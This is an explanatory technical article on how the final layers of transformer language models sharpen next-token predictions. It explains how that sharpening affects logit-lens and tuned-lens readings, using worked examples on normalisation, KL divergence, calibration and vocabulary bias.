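# How the last layers of a language model sharpen its predictions, and what that does to logit-lens and tuned-lens readings

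## How a prediction forms across layers, and why the last layers matter

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Most language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers of the same design and then convert the result into probabilities. A small model has a dozen layers and a large one has around a hundred. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, often use tools called lenses to see the prediction before it is finished. A lens converts the network's state at a chosen layer into next-token probabilities.

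These early readings are hard to interpret. Suppose a lens applied four-fifths of the way up the stack gives the token "cold" a probability of 50 per cent, and the model's final output gives it 73 per cent. The remaining layers may have computed something new about the text, or they may have only raised the probability of an answer already in place. The lens may also have distorted a state that already encoded the higher probability. The gap can be much larger, and sometimes the lens gives a higher probability than the model does. The two percentages alone don't show which explanation is right, and without knowing that, we can't tell at what depth the model's answer was formed.

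### One prompt, from tokens to probabilities

A language model given the prompt "The opposite of hot is" splits it into tokens, five if each word is one token, and looks up a vector for each. In the largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model that much of this research uses, each vector has 1,600 entries and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, according to *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist. Each position in the text then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an output from this vector and adds it to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines the residual stream as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far.

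The model predicts the sixth token from the vector at the last word, "is". Before the first layer, this vector contains no information about the other words, so a model that predicted directly from it could at best list what tends to follow "is". Attention layers add the missing information. Each layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head moves information from the vectors at earlier positions into the current one, using weights it computes from the vectors. For this prompt, some heads have to move information about "opposite" and "hot" to the vector at "is".

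The other half of each layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. It typically has four times as many neurons as the vector has entries, so a model with a width of 1,600 would have 6,400 neurons per layer. Each neuron multiplies its input weights entry by entry with the vector and sums the results, which measures how strongly some pattern is present. A nonlinear function turns that sum into the neuron's activation. The neuron then scales its output weights, a vector as long as the residual stream, by the activation and adds the result to the stream. For example, a neuron might respond to a request for the opposite of a temperature and have output weights that favour "cold", though a real model would probably spread this work over many neurons. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts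 in the Vocabulary Space*, split the output of MLP layers into these single-vector contributions and found that many of them promote concepts a human reader can name.

*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the whole computation into two lines. With $h_\ell$ for the residual vector after layer $\ell$, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ for what the attention and the MLP of that layer add,

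$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_L)\big),$$

where $L$ is the last layer. Some models, such as the Pythia family, run the attention and the MLP side by side instead of one after the other, but both still add to the same vector.

The second line describes the way out of the stack. First comes the final norm. In its older form, LayerNorm, it subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The unembedding $W_U$ is a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. Multiplying a row with the normalised vector gives that token's score, its logit. Softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

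$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}.$$

Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the final vector is $h_L = h_\ell + u_\ell$, where $h_\ell$ is the vector at an earlier layer $\ell$ and $u_\ell$, the late update, is everything added after it. The late update causes most of the problems with lenses. The logit lens, the simplest one, applies the final norm and the unembedding to $h_\ell$ and leaves out $u_\ell$. The norm divides by a number that depends on the whole vector, so the same late update changes the logits less when $h_\ell$ is long. A layer can therefore shrink every difference between logits by adding a large component that the unembedding maps to nearly zero.

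Now give the model a vocabulary of four tokens and some invented scores:

| Token | Logit at an earlier layer | Probability | Logit at the output | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 2.08 | 0.50 | 4.16 | 0.73 |
| warm | 1.39 | 0.25 | 2.77 | 0.18 |
| freezing | 0.69 | 0.125 | 1.39 | 0.045 |
| not | 0.69 | 0.125 | 1.39 | 0.045 |

Here the late update only doubles every logit. This raises the probability of "cold" from 50 to 73 per cent but leaves the order of the tokens unchanged. Real late updates are less tidy, but the example shows that probabilities can change considerably while the ranking stays the same.

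### Entropy and KL divergence

Two quantities recur in the literature on layer readings, and both come in bits when the logarithms have base 2. Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v.$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The earlier layer's prediction in the table has an entropy of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits, and the output has about 1.19. The entropy would be 2 bits if all four tokens were equally likely, and about 15.6 bits if every token in GPT-2's vocabulary were.

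Entropy takes no account of which token holds which probability. If the earlier layer had put 50 per cent on "warm" and 25 on "cold", its entropy would still be 1.75 bits. To compare a reading with the output one needs a measure of two distributions, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p_v \log_2 \frac{p_v}{q_v}.$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$, where $p$ is the output and $q$ is the reading, is the average number of extra bits needed to encode tokens drawn from the output with a code designed for the reading. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. For the table, it is about 0.18 bits, and swapping "warm" and "cold" in the reading raises it to 0.72.

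KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Taking the reading as $p$ and the output as $q$ gives 0.21 bits for the table instead of 0.18. Nostalgebraist at first pictured the readings as moving along a path, jumping after the input and then smoothly approaching the output. After a commenter objected, an addendum to *interpreting GPT* conceded that this picture was misleading, because KL divergence does not measure distance in any space.

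### Calibration

Calibration measures how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is correct, so unlike either of these quantities, it depends on the right answer. When a well-calibrated model gives its top token a probability of 70 per cent, that token is correct about 70 per cent of the time.

The standard summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, set it out for next-token prediction as follows. Take the model's leading token on each of $N$ examples, record its probability and whether it was correct, and sort the examples into bins by that probability. In each bin $B_m$, compare the average confidence with the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

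$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Suppose 100 predictions fall into two bins. The first bin has 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.90, and 45 are correct, so its accuracy is 0.75 and the gap is 0.15. The second has 40 predictions with an average confidence of 0.60, and 26 are correct, so its accuracy is 0.65 and the gap is 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The first bin is overconfident and the second is underconfident, but the formula takes absolute values, so the two errors add up instead of cancelling. ECE therefore doesn't show the direction of the errors, but a reliability diagram does, because it plots accuracy against confidence for each bin.

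A poor predictor can have a low expected calibration error (ECE). On questions with four options, a reading that gives each option 25 per cent and is right a quarter of the time has an ECE of zero. Early layers can therefore look well calibrated even when their readings barely favour any option.

Calibration can also change while accuracy stays the same. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that the calibration of neural networks had worsened even as their classification errors fell. It recommended correcting this with temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one positive number chosen on held-out data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this leaves classification accuracy unchanged. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change which class has the highest logit. Doubling the logits, as in the table, is temperature scaling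 with a temperature of one half, so late layers that did only this would change a model's ECE without changing any of its top predictions.

### Calibrated to what?

People use two references to judge whether a layer is overconfident. One is the correct token, taken from the text or an answer key. The other is the model's own final distribution, whether or not that distribution is any good.

A layer's prediction can be overconfident relative to the correct tokens but underconfident relative to the model's output. Suppose that on 100 prompts an earlier layer gives its leading token a probability of 50 per cent, the output gives the same token 73 per cent, and the token is correct 40 times. The layer is then overconfident by 10 points relative to the correct tokens and underconfident by 23 relative to the output. The late layers have moved the probability further from the token's actual accuracy,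 and a lens that reproduced the output exactly would also reproduce the model's overconfidence.

Here, "calibration" on its own means calibration with respect to the correct token, and "agreement with the output" means closeness to the model's final distribution.

Published work differs in whether it compares a layer's prediction with the correct answer or with the model's final output. A lens can improve on one comparison and get worse on the other. Joshi and colleagues use the correct answer, scoring each layer by accuracy and ECE on multiple-choice questions. The rank plots in *interpreting GPT* follow the model's final top guess through the layers, and the post warns that this is not the true token. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) use both references in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. They train their lens to minimise its KL divergence from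 the final distribution, and they also report its perplexity, which depends on the probability it gives to the actual next token.

### Iterative inference and the claim about late layers

The expectation that a network's middle layers hold a readable prediction comes from an idea first worked out for image classifiers. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) proposes that in networks whose layers add to a running vector, a group of successive layers estimates the same features repeatedly, roughly at first and then more precisely. This challenged the common view that each layer computes a new and more abstract description of its input. The paper's formal condition is that a feature's value at any layer in the group equals, on average, its final value, so early estimates are noisy but unbiased.

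Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, offered a different definition. Write $F_j(h_j)$ for what the next layer adds to $h_j$, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, the penalty that training attaches to a poor prediction. If the additions are small, a first-order expansion gives

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_\ell) + \sum_{j=\ell}^{L-1} F_j(h_j)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j}.$$

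Training pushes the left side down, so it favours additions that make the terms of the sum negative by pointing against the gradient of the loss. Each layer then amounts to a small step of gradient descent on the running vector instead of on the weights. Belrose and colleagues observe that the argument holds for any network with residual connections, and they treat each transformer layer as an incremental update to a latent prediction of the next token. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) similarly describes the residual stream as a path on which every point corresponds to a distribution over tokens.

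The two definitions differ in the same way as the two references for calibration. Greff and colleagues measure progress towards the network's own final value, whereas Jastrzębski and colleagues measure it by the loss, which depends on the right answer. A network that steadily approached a wrong answer would meet the first definition but not the second. The derivation also assumes that the additions are small, and whether they are in the last layers of a language model has to be measured.

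The circuit hypothesis, a counterpart to iterative inference, holds that particular components do specialised jobs along distinct pathways. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) calls the two hypotheses non-competing, but Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, see an unresolved tension between them. The two look compatible at least in late layers, where a neuron could specialise in lowering the logits of a few tokens and still contribute to a gradual refinement.

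A narrower claim than iterative inference is that the prediction already exists before the last few layers, which mainly adjust it by making some tokens more likely and others less, and by changing how concentrated the distribution is. Lad and colleagues call this residual sharpening, the last of their four proposed stages, and think suppression plays the largest part in it. If they are right, a reading from just before those layers can have the same top token as the output but a quite different confidence. It would count against them if tokens with negligible probability in the earlier readings regularly became the top token at the very end, provided that the lens was not at fault.

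## Reading a layer with the logit lens, and what the reading leaves out

The logit lens treats a layer's residual vector as if it were the last one:

$$z_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell), \qquad q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(z_\ell).$$

The method needs no training, and a single run of the model supplies the vectors of all layers. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) points out that the reading at the last layer equals the model's own output, so comparing the two is a quick check on the code. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a reading as the model's prediction assuming the later layers add nothing. This amounts to setting the late update $u_\ell$ to zero.

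Nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 with GPT-2, which uses a matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the input and the transpose of that matrix to turn vectors into scores at the output. Nostalgebraist wondered whether the vectors in between would also make sense in terms of the vocabulary. In the 48-layer version, they mostly did. Early layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, such as a word of the right part of speech, and later layers gave better guesses. For example, after "an aut" in a passage about GPT-3, the reading was "oreceptor" before it changed to "oregressive" in later layers.

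One example in *interpreting GPT* went differently. In a text that used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, the model predicted the second "plasma" correctly, but the readings ranked it poorly until the last few layers. Each reading covers only one position, so the information may have been present at another position earlier, even though the readings look like a late change of answer rather than sharpening. Late attention heads could have copied it from the position of the first "plasma", where the intermediate layers kept that token at an unusually high rank.

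The logit lens assumes that intermediate layers store information in the same format as the final layer, which they need not do. Nostalgebraist imagined a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2 but has each layer rotate the vector before doing anything else. Its output would be identical and its intermediate vectors would contain the same information, but the lens would produce nonsense. Ordinary training might discourage such rotations, because each layer adds to the vector, which makes it easy to leave the existing coordinates alone, and because the usual penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, calls the assumption of a shared format the lens's critical limitation and notes that the lens gives only correlational evidence. A token can rank high in a reading even if the later layers don't use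 it.

### Choices that change the reading

Researchers can read the vector at any position, and nostalgebraist read the vectors at all of them. According to *PatchLens* (2026), the usual display is a heatmap of layers against positions, with the top token and one number in each cell. Researchers studying question answering more often read only the vector at the last token of the prompt, which predicts only the first token of the answer.

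Researchers can also take a reading in the middle of a layer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count characters, takes one reading before the attention and another before the MLP to trace a change in the prediction to one or the other.

Measured confidence also depends on which tokens are counted. *A Layer-wise Study* uses questions that the model answers with A or B. It measures confidence both as the probability of the top token in the whole vocabulary and as the probability of the leading letter after A and B are rescaled to sum to one. In the middle layers the top token is often an ordinary word, so the first measure doesn't reflect confidence in the answer there. The two measures gave similar calibration errors for all the large effects but opposite signs for one small effect.

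How the final norm is handled matters more than any of this for measuring confidence. In the 2020 plots, nostalgebraist normalised each vector but left out the learned scale and shift. A course page from the Bau Lab at Northeastern University gives the lens formula with no norm. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.ActivationCache*, a documentation page for the widely used software library, describes dividing every layer's vector by the size of the model's final vector on that prompt. The library's newer code, shown in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), computes the size separately for each layer, as the formula above does.

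Suppose that a layer's vector has a size of 3, that the final vector has a size of 6, and that the vocabulary has three tokens. The same vector then gives three different confidences:

| Vector divided by | Logits | Probability of the top token |
|---|---|---|
| Its own size, 3 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 |
| The final vector's size, 6 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51 |
| Nothing | 6, 3, 0 | 0.95 |

The order of the tokens is the same in every row, so the divisor matters little in a study that reports only ranks. TransformerLens' own example confirms this. In it, a tiny model is given the prompt "Why did the chicken cross the", and the newer code prints the same list of ranks for "road" as the one in the documentation. With ranks counted from zero, "road" starts at 4,442, improves to 78 before the seventh layer, falls back to 387 before the eighth and last layer, and ends at 6.

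Without normalization, confidence also tends to rise with depth because the vector gets longer. Its length grows by about 4.5 per cent per layer over most of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, according to the blog post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*. A researcher who skips normalization would see confidence rise steadily even if the vector never changed direction.

The last choice is whether to keep the final layer in the probe. The plain lens produced little of use on GPT-Neo, a family of open models in the style of GPT-3, so nostalgebraist tried an extended version in 2021. With $F_L(h)$ for what the last layer would add to a vector $h$, it reads

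$$z_\ell^{\mathrm{ext}} = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\big(h_\ell + F_L(h_\ell)\big).$$

Belrose and colleagues found this extended reading only partly successful. It also complicates any claim about late layers, because the last layer normally receives $h_{L-1}$ but here receives a vector from much earlier in the stack, which it wasn't trained to process. The extended reading may therefore include some late sharpening, but applied to the wrong input.

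All these versions assume that the layers leave the residual stream unnormalised. Some transformers use a "post-LN" design, which normalises the stream after every addition. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing network of this kind, therefore extends the lens to account for all the normalisations that an intermediate vector has yet to go through.

### The scale term and the direct term

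We can write down the gap between a reading and the output exactly. In a model with RMSNorm, the norm divides $h_\ell$ by its root-mean-square size, $r_\ell$. The norm's learned scales, or gains, are fixed after training, so we can multiply them into the columns of the unembedding beforehand. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains that all the learned parts of a norm can move into neighbouring weights this way, but the division by size cannot, because it depends on the input.

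With the gains folded in, the lens logits are $z_\ell = W_U h_\ell / r_\ell$. Substituting $h_L = h_\ell + u_\ell$ into the model's output gives

$$z_L = \frac{W_U (h_\ell + u_\ell)}{r_L} = \underbrace{\frac{r_\ell}{r_L}\, z_\ell}_{\text{scale term}} + \underbrace{\frac{W_U u_\ell}{r_L}}_{\text{direct term}}.$$

This is exact except for a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid division by zero. The scale term multiplies every lens logit by the same positive number, so it acts as a temperature of $r_L / r_\ell$ and can't reorder the tokens. The direct term adds an amount to each logit that can vary by token, so it can raise the leading token's logit, lower other logits or put a new token on top. If it adds the same amount to every logit, the probabilities don't change.

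A growing residual vector makes the scale term smaller than one, which flattens the prediction. At 4.5 per cent growth per layer, the vector doubles in about 16 layers, and the scale term over those layers is one half. The output is then sharper than the reading only if the direct term more than makes up for the flattening.

The post on residual norms found that the length of the residual vector falls in some models from EleutherAI, the group behind GPT-Neo and Pythia. According to a comment under the post, the decreases all come in the last two layers. Where the length falls, the scale term is above one and sharpens the prediction. The post describes the fall as unexpected, because layers see only normalised vectors and so have trouble telling how much they would need to subtract.

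The two terms aren't independent, since $u_\ell$ also determines $r_L$. Suppose the late layers add a second copy of $h_\ell$. The vector doubles, so the scale term halves every logit, and the direct term adds the other half back. Lens logits of (2, 1, 0) become (1, 0.5, 0) plus (1, 0.5, 0), which is (2, 1, 0) again, so confidence doesn't change. To sharpen a prediction without changing the order of the tokens, the late layers have to enlarge the part of the vector that affects the logits relative to the part that doesn't. They can write along the directions of particular tokens, or cancel some of the part that doesn't affect the logits. Entropy neurons change confidence in roughly the second way, by adding to that part or cancelling some of it.

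LayerNorm complicates the picture in one respect. The argument carries over once the standard deviation $\sigma$ replaces $r$ and both vectors have had their means removed, but LayerNorm also adds a learned shift. As *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) sets out, this gives every token a fixed offset in its logit, whatever the input. Call the offsets $b$ and let $s = \sigma_\ell / \sigma_L$. Then

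$$z_L = s\,z_\ell + (1-s)\,b + \frac{W_U u_\ell}{\sigma_L}.$$

Rescaling alone can change the top token, because the offsets don't shrink with the rest of each logit. For example, suppose the lens logits are (2, 1, 0), where the second includes an offset of 2 and the others have no offset. If the vector doubles in size and the direct term is zero, the part that depends on the input goes from (2, −1, 0) to (1, −0.5, 0). Adding the offset back gives logits of (1, 1.5, 0), so the second token is now on top. TransformerLens lets users leave the bias out of the reading, which restores the simpler formula, but then the reading at the last layer no longer matches the model's output.

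Since $u_\ell$ is a sum, the direct term can be divided among the components that produced it. This division works as a description of one run, but it is less reliable for predicting what would happen without a component, because removing it would also change $r_L$. Baroni and colleagues measured the discrepancy for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of text. For each head, they compared its share of the correct token's logit, computed with the final vector's size held fixed, with the change in that logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final vector. The two differed by 49 per cent of the average effect. The team then fine-tuned a version of the model in which every LayerNorm divides by a fixed number, and the discrepancy disappeared. This version's loss was less than 0.1 higher than that of the better of two versions with LayerNorm. Such a model has no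 scale term, so its lens logits differ from the output only by what the late layers add directly.

### One reading, three possible outputs

Suppose a lens gives tokens A, B and C logits of 2, 1 and 0. The table shows what the output would be after three different late updates.

| What the late update does | Output logits | Probabilities of A, B, C | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the reading itself) | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1.20 |
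| Halves the scale | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 1.47 |
| Lowers B by 2 | 2, −1, 0 | 0.84, 0.04, 0.11 | 0.76 |
| Lowers A by 1.5 | 0.5, 1, 0 | 0.31, 0.51, 0.19 | 1.47 |

Halving the scale of the logits makes the lens look overconfident, since it gave A 67 per cent and the model gives it 51. This happens when the late layers add only material that the unembedding maps to zero. If that material is at right angles to $h_\ell$, it has to be about 1.7 times as large as $h_\ell$ to double the vector's length and so halve the scale. Lowering B's logit makes the same lens look underconfident, because A gains probability from B even though its own logit hasn't changed. Lowering A's logit by 1.5 makes the lens wrong about which token the model ranks first.

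The second and fourth rows have the same entropy, so a plot of entropy by layer would show the same rise in both cases but not that the top token had changed in one of them.

Real updates combine the two terms, and their effects on the top probability can cancel. If the late layers halve the scale and also lower B by 2, the output logits are (1, −1.5, 0) and A gets 69 per cent, close to the 67 per cent in the reading. But B has fallen from 24 per cent to 6, and C has risen from 9 to 25. So the late layers may have changed the other probabilities substantially even when the reading and the output agree on the top one.

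### Vocabulary bias

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues described problems with the logit lens on the models of the time. Their clearest measurement was of its bias towards particular tokens. They averaged the probability the lens gave each token at a layer over a large sample of text, did the same for the model's output, and calculated the KL divergence between the two averages. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, this divergence was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The same measure between the outputs of Pythia 160M and the far larger Pythia 12B was 0.0068 bits.

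The KL divergence between two averages can't exceed the average of the individual divergences, so the readings from those layers were at least 4 to 5 bits from the output on average across positions, and possibly much more.

Late sharpening could produce some of this bias. If the last layers suppressed the same tokens every time, all earlier readings would give those tokens too much probability, and the bias would persist until near the end of the stack, as it did in GPT-Neo. A flat reading could also produce a large bias on its own. A reading spread evenly over a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's has an entropy of 15.6 bits. If the averaged output had an entropy of 10 bits, an invented but plausible figure, the bias would be 5.6 bits even though the lens gave every token the same probability.

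Two details suggest that sharpening doesn't fully explain the bias. Belrose and colleagues kept the last layer in the probe when they measured the bias, so it can't come only from leaving that layer out, though the layer may have had less effect because it received an unfamiliar vector. They also show a passage where the extended lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, while their trained correction, the tuned lens, gave sensible ones. If those earlier layers did contain a sensible prediction, the extended lens distorted it. Sharpening an existing prediction wouldn't turn a meaningless list of top tokens into a meaningful one.

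Belrose and colleagues suggest a more general cause. Setting the late update to zero is arbitrary, because a real late update may be far from zero on average. The layers after $\ell$ might add roughly the same vector on every input, and the model would come to depend on it as a constant. A lens that omits this constant would make the same error on every input. Adding the constant wouldn't refine a prediction in the sense of residual sharpening, because the constant doesn't depend on the current text.

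### Can the readings be beliefs?

Nostalgebraist described the lens as showing what GPT "believes" after each step, and it is natural to read the predictions across layers as GPT gradually forming a belief. Belrose and colleagues object that a rational agent's beliefs shouldn't move in a predictable direction. If you know that tomorrow you will be more confident of rain, you should be more confident today. Someone whose beliefs move predictably will accept bets that lose money on average, and so will someone who bets using a biased lens's probabilities.

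Suppose the lens gives the token "the" an average probability of 1 per cent, while the output gives it 5 per cent, which matches its frequency in the text. Someone sells tickets that pay a dollar if the next token is "the", each priced at the lens's current probability. Anyone who buys a ticket at every position pays 1 cent per ticket on average and gets back 5. The buyer only needs to know that the lens underestimates "the".

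The argument does show that biased readings can't be the successive beliefs of a rational agent. The profit depends on the output's averages being close to the real token frequencies. The tiny gap between the two Pythia models fits that assumption but doesn't test it, because it is a measure of how much the models differ from each other, not from the text.

The argument doesn't show that the layer is missing anything. Suppose a model's last layers always double the logits, and its output is well calibrated. If an earlier reading gives "cold" 50 per cent and the output gives it 73, a gambler could buy "cold" from the lens at 50 cents a ticket and make 23 cents on each, on average. But the earlier vector already determines the output, and the late layers add no new evidence. The gambler profits because the lens doesn't apply a known final step. Late sharpening would be expected to produce a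 predictable update like this, so the update gives no reason to think that the layer held a worse prediction.

The bias measure can also miss predictable updates. For example, suppose the output gives two tokens 90 and 10 per cent in half of contexts, and 10 and 90 in the other half. A lens that gives them 70 and 30 in the first half and 30 and 70 in the second is underconfident in a predictable way, because the output always gives the lens's top token a higher probability. But both tokens average 50 per cent in the lens and in the output, so the measured bias is zero. Vocabulary bias can therefore be low even when confidence changes strongly in the late layers.

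A reading can also have low bias without using the context. A lens that in every context gave each token its overall frequency in the text would have no bias if the output matched those frequencies on average. Early layers may tend toward such predictions. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), which uses the tuned lens, reports that frequent tokens dominate early predictions.

### Echoed inputs and drifting representations

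The lens failed more obviously on two other models, BLOOM and OPT 125M. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of these models' layers, the top token was often the input token itself rather than a plausible continuation. After "hot", for example, the lens would predict "hot". Nostalgebraist had remarked that GPT-2's layers, by contrast, almost never look like the input.

The logit lens can echo the input token because that token's vector stays in the residual stream until some layer cancels it. If the model uses the same matrix to embed and unembed, as GPT-2 does, the remaining part of the vector can give the input token a high score. In BLOOM, the lens often gave the input token a very high probability, so its readings looked confident but reflected the token just read rather than a prediction of the next one.

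Late suppression could remove the echo, as in the last row of the three-token table, where lowering the leader lets another token take over. Whether that counts as sharpening depends on where the eventual answer ranked before the echo was removed. If it was already second, the late layers only had to suppress the echo, but if it ranked far lower, they or the layers before them had to supply the answer. A simple test would be to delete the input token from the reading and rescale the remaining probabilities. The echo alone, which spans more than half of the layers, is not evidence of late sharpening.

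The third failure arises because the format of the vectors changes between layers. Belrose and colleagues computed the covariance matrix of the residual vectors at each layer of Pythia 12B, which records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. They compared the matrices with a similarity measure that ignores overall size. Two entries with enormous variance appeared early in the stack and dominated the comparison. With those two removed, the matrices became steadily less similar as the distance between layers increased, which they call representational drift. They also report that the covariance at the final layer often differs sharply from that of the layers before it. Because the unembedding was trained on final-layer vectors, it may decode earlier ones incorrectly.

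Sharpening in the last layers can't explain the gradual drift, because the drift runs through the whole stack. The cause of the sharp change at the end is harder to identify, because the covariance matrix alone isn't enough to distinguish between several possibilities. The change comes where residual sharpening should take place, and strong writing along token directions would alter the covariance. Removing the outlier entries would also alter it, and could shrink the vector and raise the scale term. A rotation of the kind nostalgebraist imagined would change the covariance too, but would leave the prediction as it was.

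A common precaution is to read only the upper layers. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which studies how models choose between scripts, warns that lens readings can be poorly calibrated, especially in early layers, and restricts its analysis to the last ten layers. This avoids most of the accumulated drift, but nearly all of those readings still come before the sharp change at the final layer. A trained correction can compensate for that change, but if it is trained to match the model's final distribution, it will learn to reproduce the late change in confidence as well as the change in format.

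## Reading a layer with the tuned lens, and how it absorbs the late stage

The tuned lens adds a trained correction to the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to deal with vocabulary bias and representational drift. It passes a layer's residual vector through an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector, and then applies the model's own final norm and unembedding:

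$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

Each layer has its own matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$. The vector stands in for the average late update, which the logit lens sets to zero. The matrix converts the layer's format into the one the unembedding takes as input. If the matrix is the identity and the vector is zero, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

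Because the norm comes after the map, the lens can't raise confidence just by making the vector longer. Like the late layers, it has to change the vector's proportions. Suppose a vector has a part of length 3 that affects the logits and, at right angles to it, a part of length 4 that the unembedding maps to zero, so the whole vector has length 5. A matrix that deletes the second part leaves a vector of length 3. The norm then divides by a smaller number, and every logit grows by two-thirds. In the four-token example with "cold", this would raise the top probability from 50 to 66 per cent without changing the tokens' ranking.

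### Training the map

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final distribution $p$ and the reading,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D(p\,\|\,q_\ell)\big],$$

over many positions in ordinary text, while the model's weights stay fixed. The correct next token doesn't appear in this loss. Belrose and colleagues left it out because a probe trained on correct tokens has an incentive to learn things that the model itself never learned.

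Every map started at the identity, so training began from the logit lens. It ran for 250 steps of stochastic gradient descent with Nesterov momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Each step used 262,144 tokens, for a total of about 65.5 million. The learning rate began at 1.0 and fell linearly, and the weight decay was 0.001. *LatentLens* (2026), a study of image inputs that follows the same recipe closely, points out that the weight decay pulls each map towards the identity. The tuned lens therefore stays close to the logit lens in directions where changing the map would barely reduce the training loss.

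Where possible, the team trained the maps on the validation set of each model's own pretraining data. GPT-2 and BLOOM had no public validation set, so the team used the Pile's instead. The Pile is a large open text collection. Training a full set of maps took less than an hour on one machine with eight A40 graphics cards.

Reusing the model's unembedding keeps the maps small. For the largest GPT-2, with a width of 1,600, each layer's matrix has about 2.6 million entries, whereas a new unembedding for each layer would have about 80 million. The new unembeddings that Belrose and colleagues trained needed considerably more steps and larger batches, and often had worse perplexity.

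### What the 2023 tests found

Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters. Its perplexity was consistently lower than the logit lens's and varied less between independently trained models. On BLOOM 560M, it was lower whether or not they kept the model's last layer in the probe, so the map corrects something that the extra layer doesn't. The vocabulary bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B, which was 4 to 5 bits in most layers with the logit lens, also fell substantially.

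They next applied the map trained for one layer of Pythia 12B to the vectors of another and recorded how much the cross-entropy loss rose. It rose only a little between nearby layers, and more between layers whose covariance matrices were less similar (the rank correlation between similarity and loss increase was −0.78). We would expect this if the format drifts gradually and the maps undo the drift. The loss rose more when maps trained on layers with the outlier entries were applied to layers without them than in the opposite direction.

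Maps trained on a base model also worked on a fine-tuned one. The team trained a lens on LLaMA 13B and used it on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, with Vicuna's own unembedding. On chat data, they found no significant difference from a lens trained on Vicuna. On general text, the KL divergence rose by at most 0.3 bits per byte. They took this as evidence that fine-tuning barely affects the representations the lens uses. But at roughly four bytes per token, 0.3 bits per byte is more than one bit per token, which is a large difference when comparing confidence. One chat model from 2023 is also weak evidence about models that go through much heavier training after pretraining.

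Estimates of when an answer settles depended heavily on the choice of lens. Belrose and colleagues defined an example's prediction depth as the number of layers after which the top answer stops changing. They expected examples that take longer to learn to need more layers, so they compared prediction depth with how late in training Pythia 12B settled on its answer. With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all 11 tasks for which they reported it, and higher than with the logit lens on 8 of them. On a task about duplicate questions, it was 0.585 with the tuned lens but −0.340 with the logit lens, which would have suggested that examples learned later need fewer layers.

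#### Does the lens use what the model uses?

A probe can predict the output from features that the model ignores, so Belrose and colleagues also ran causal tests. They searched for the direction in the residual stream whose erasure changes the lens's reading the most. To erase a direction, they replaced the vector's component along it with that component's average over the dataset. They then repeated the search, each time considering only directions at right angles to those already found. Finally, they erased the same directions from the model's own vectors and ran the remaining layers.

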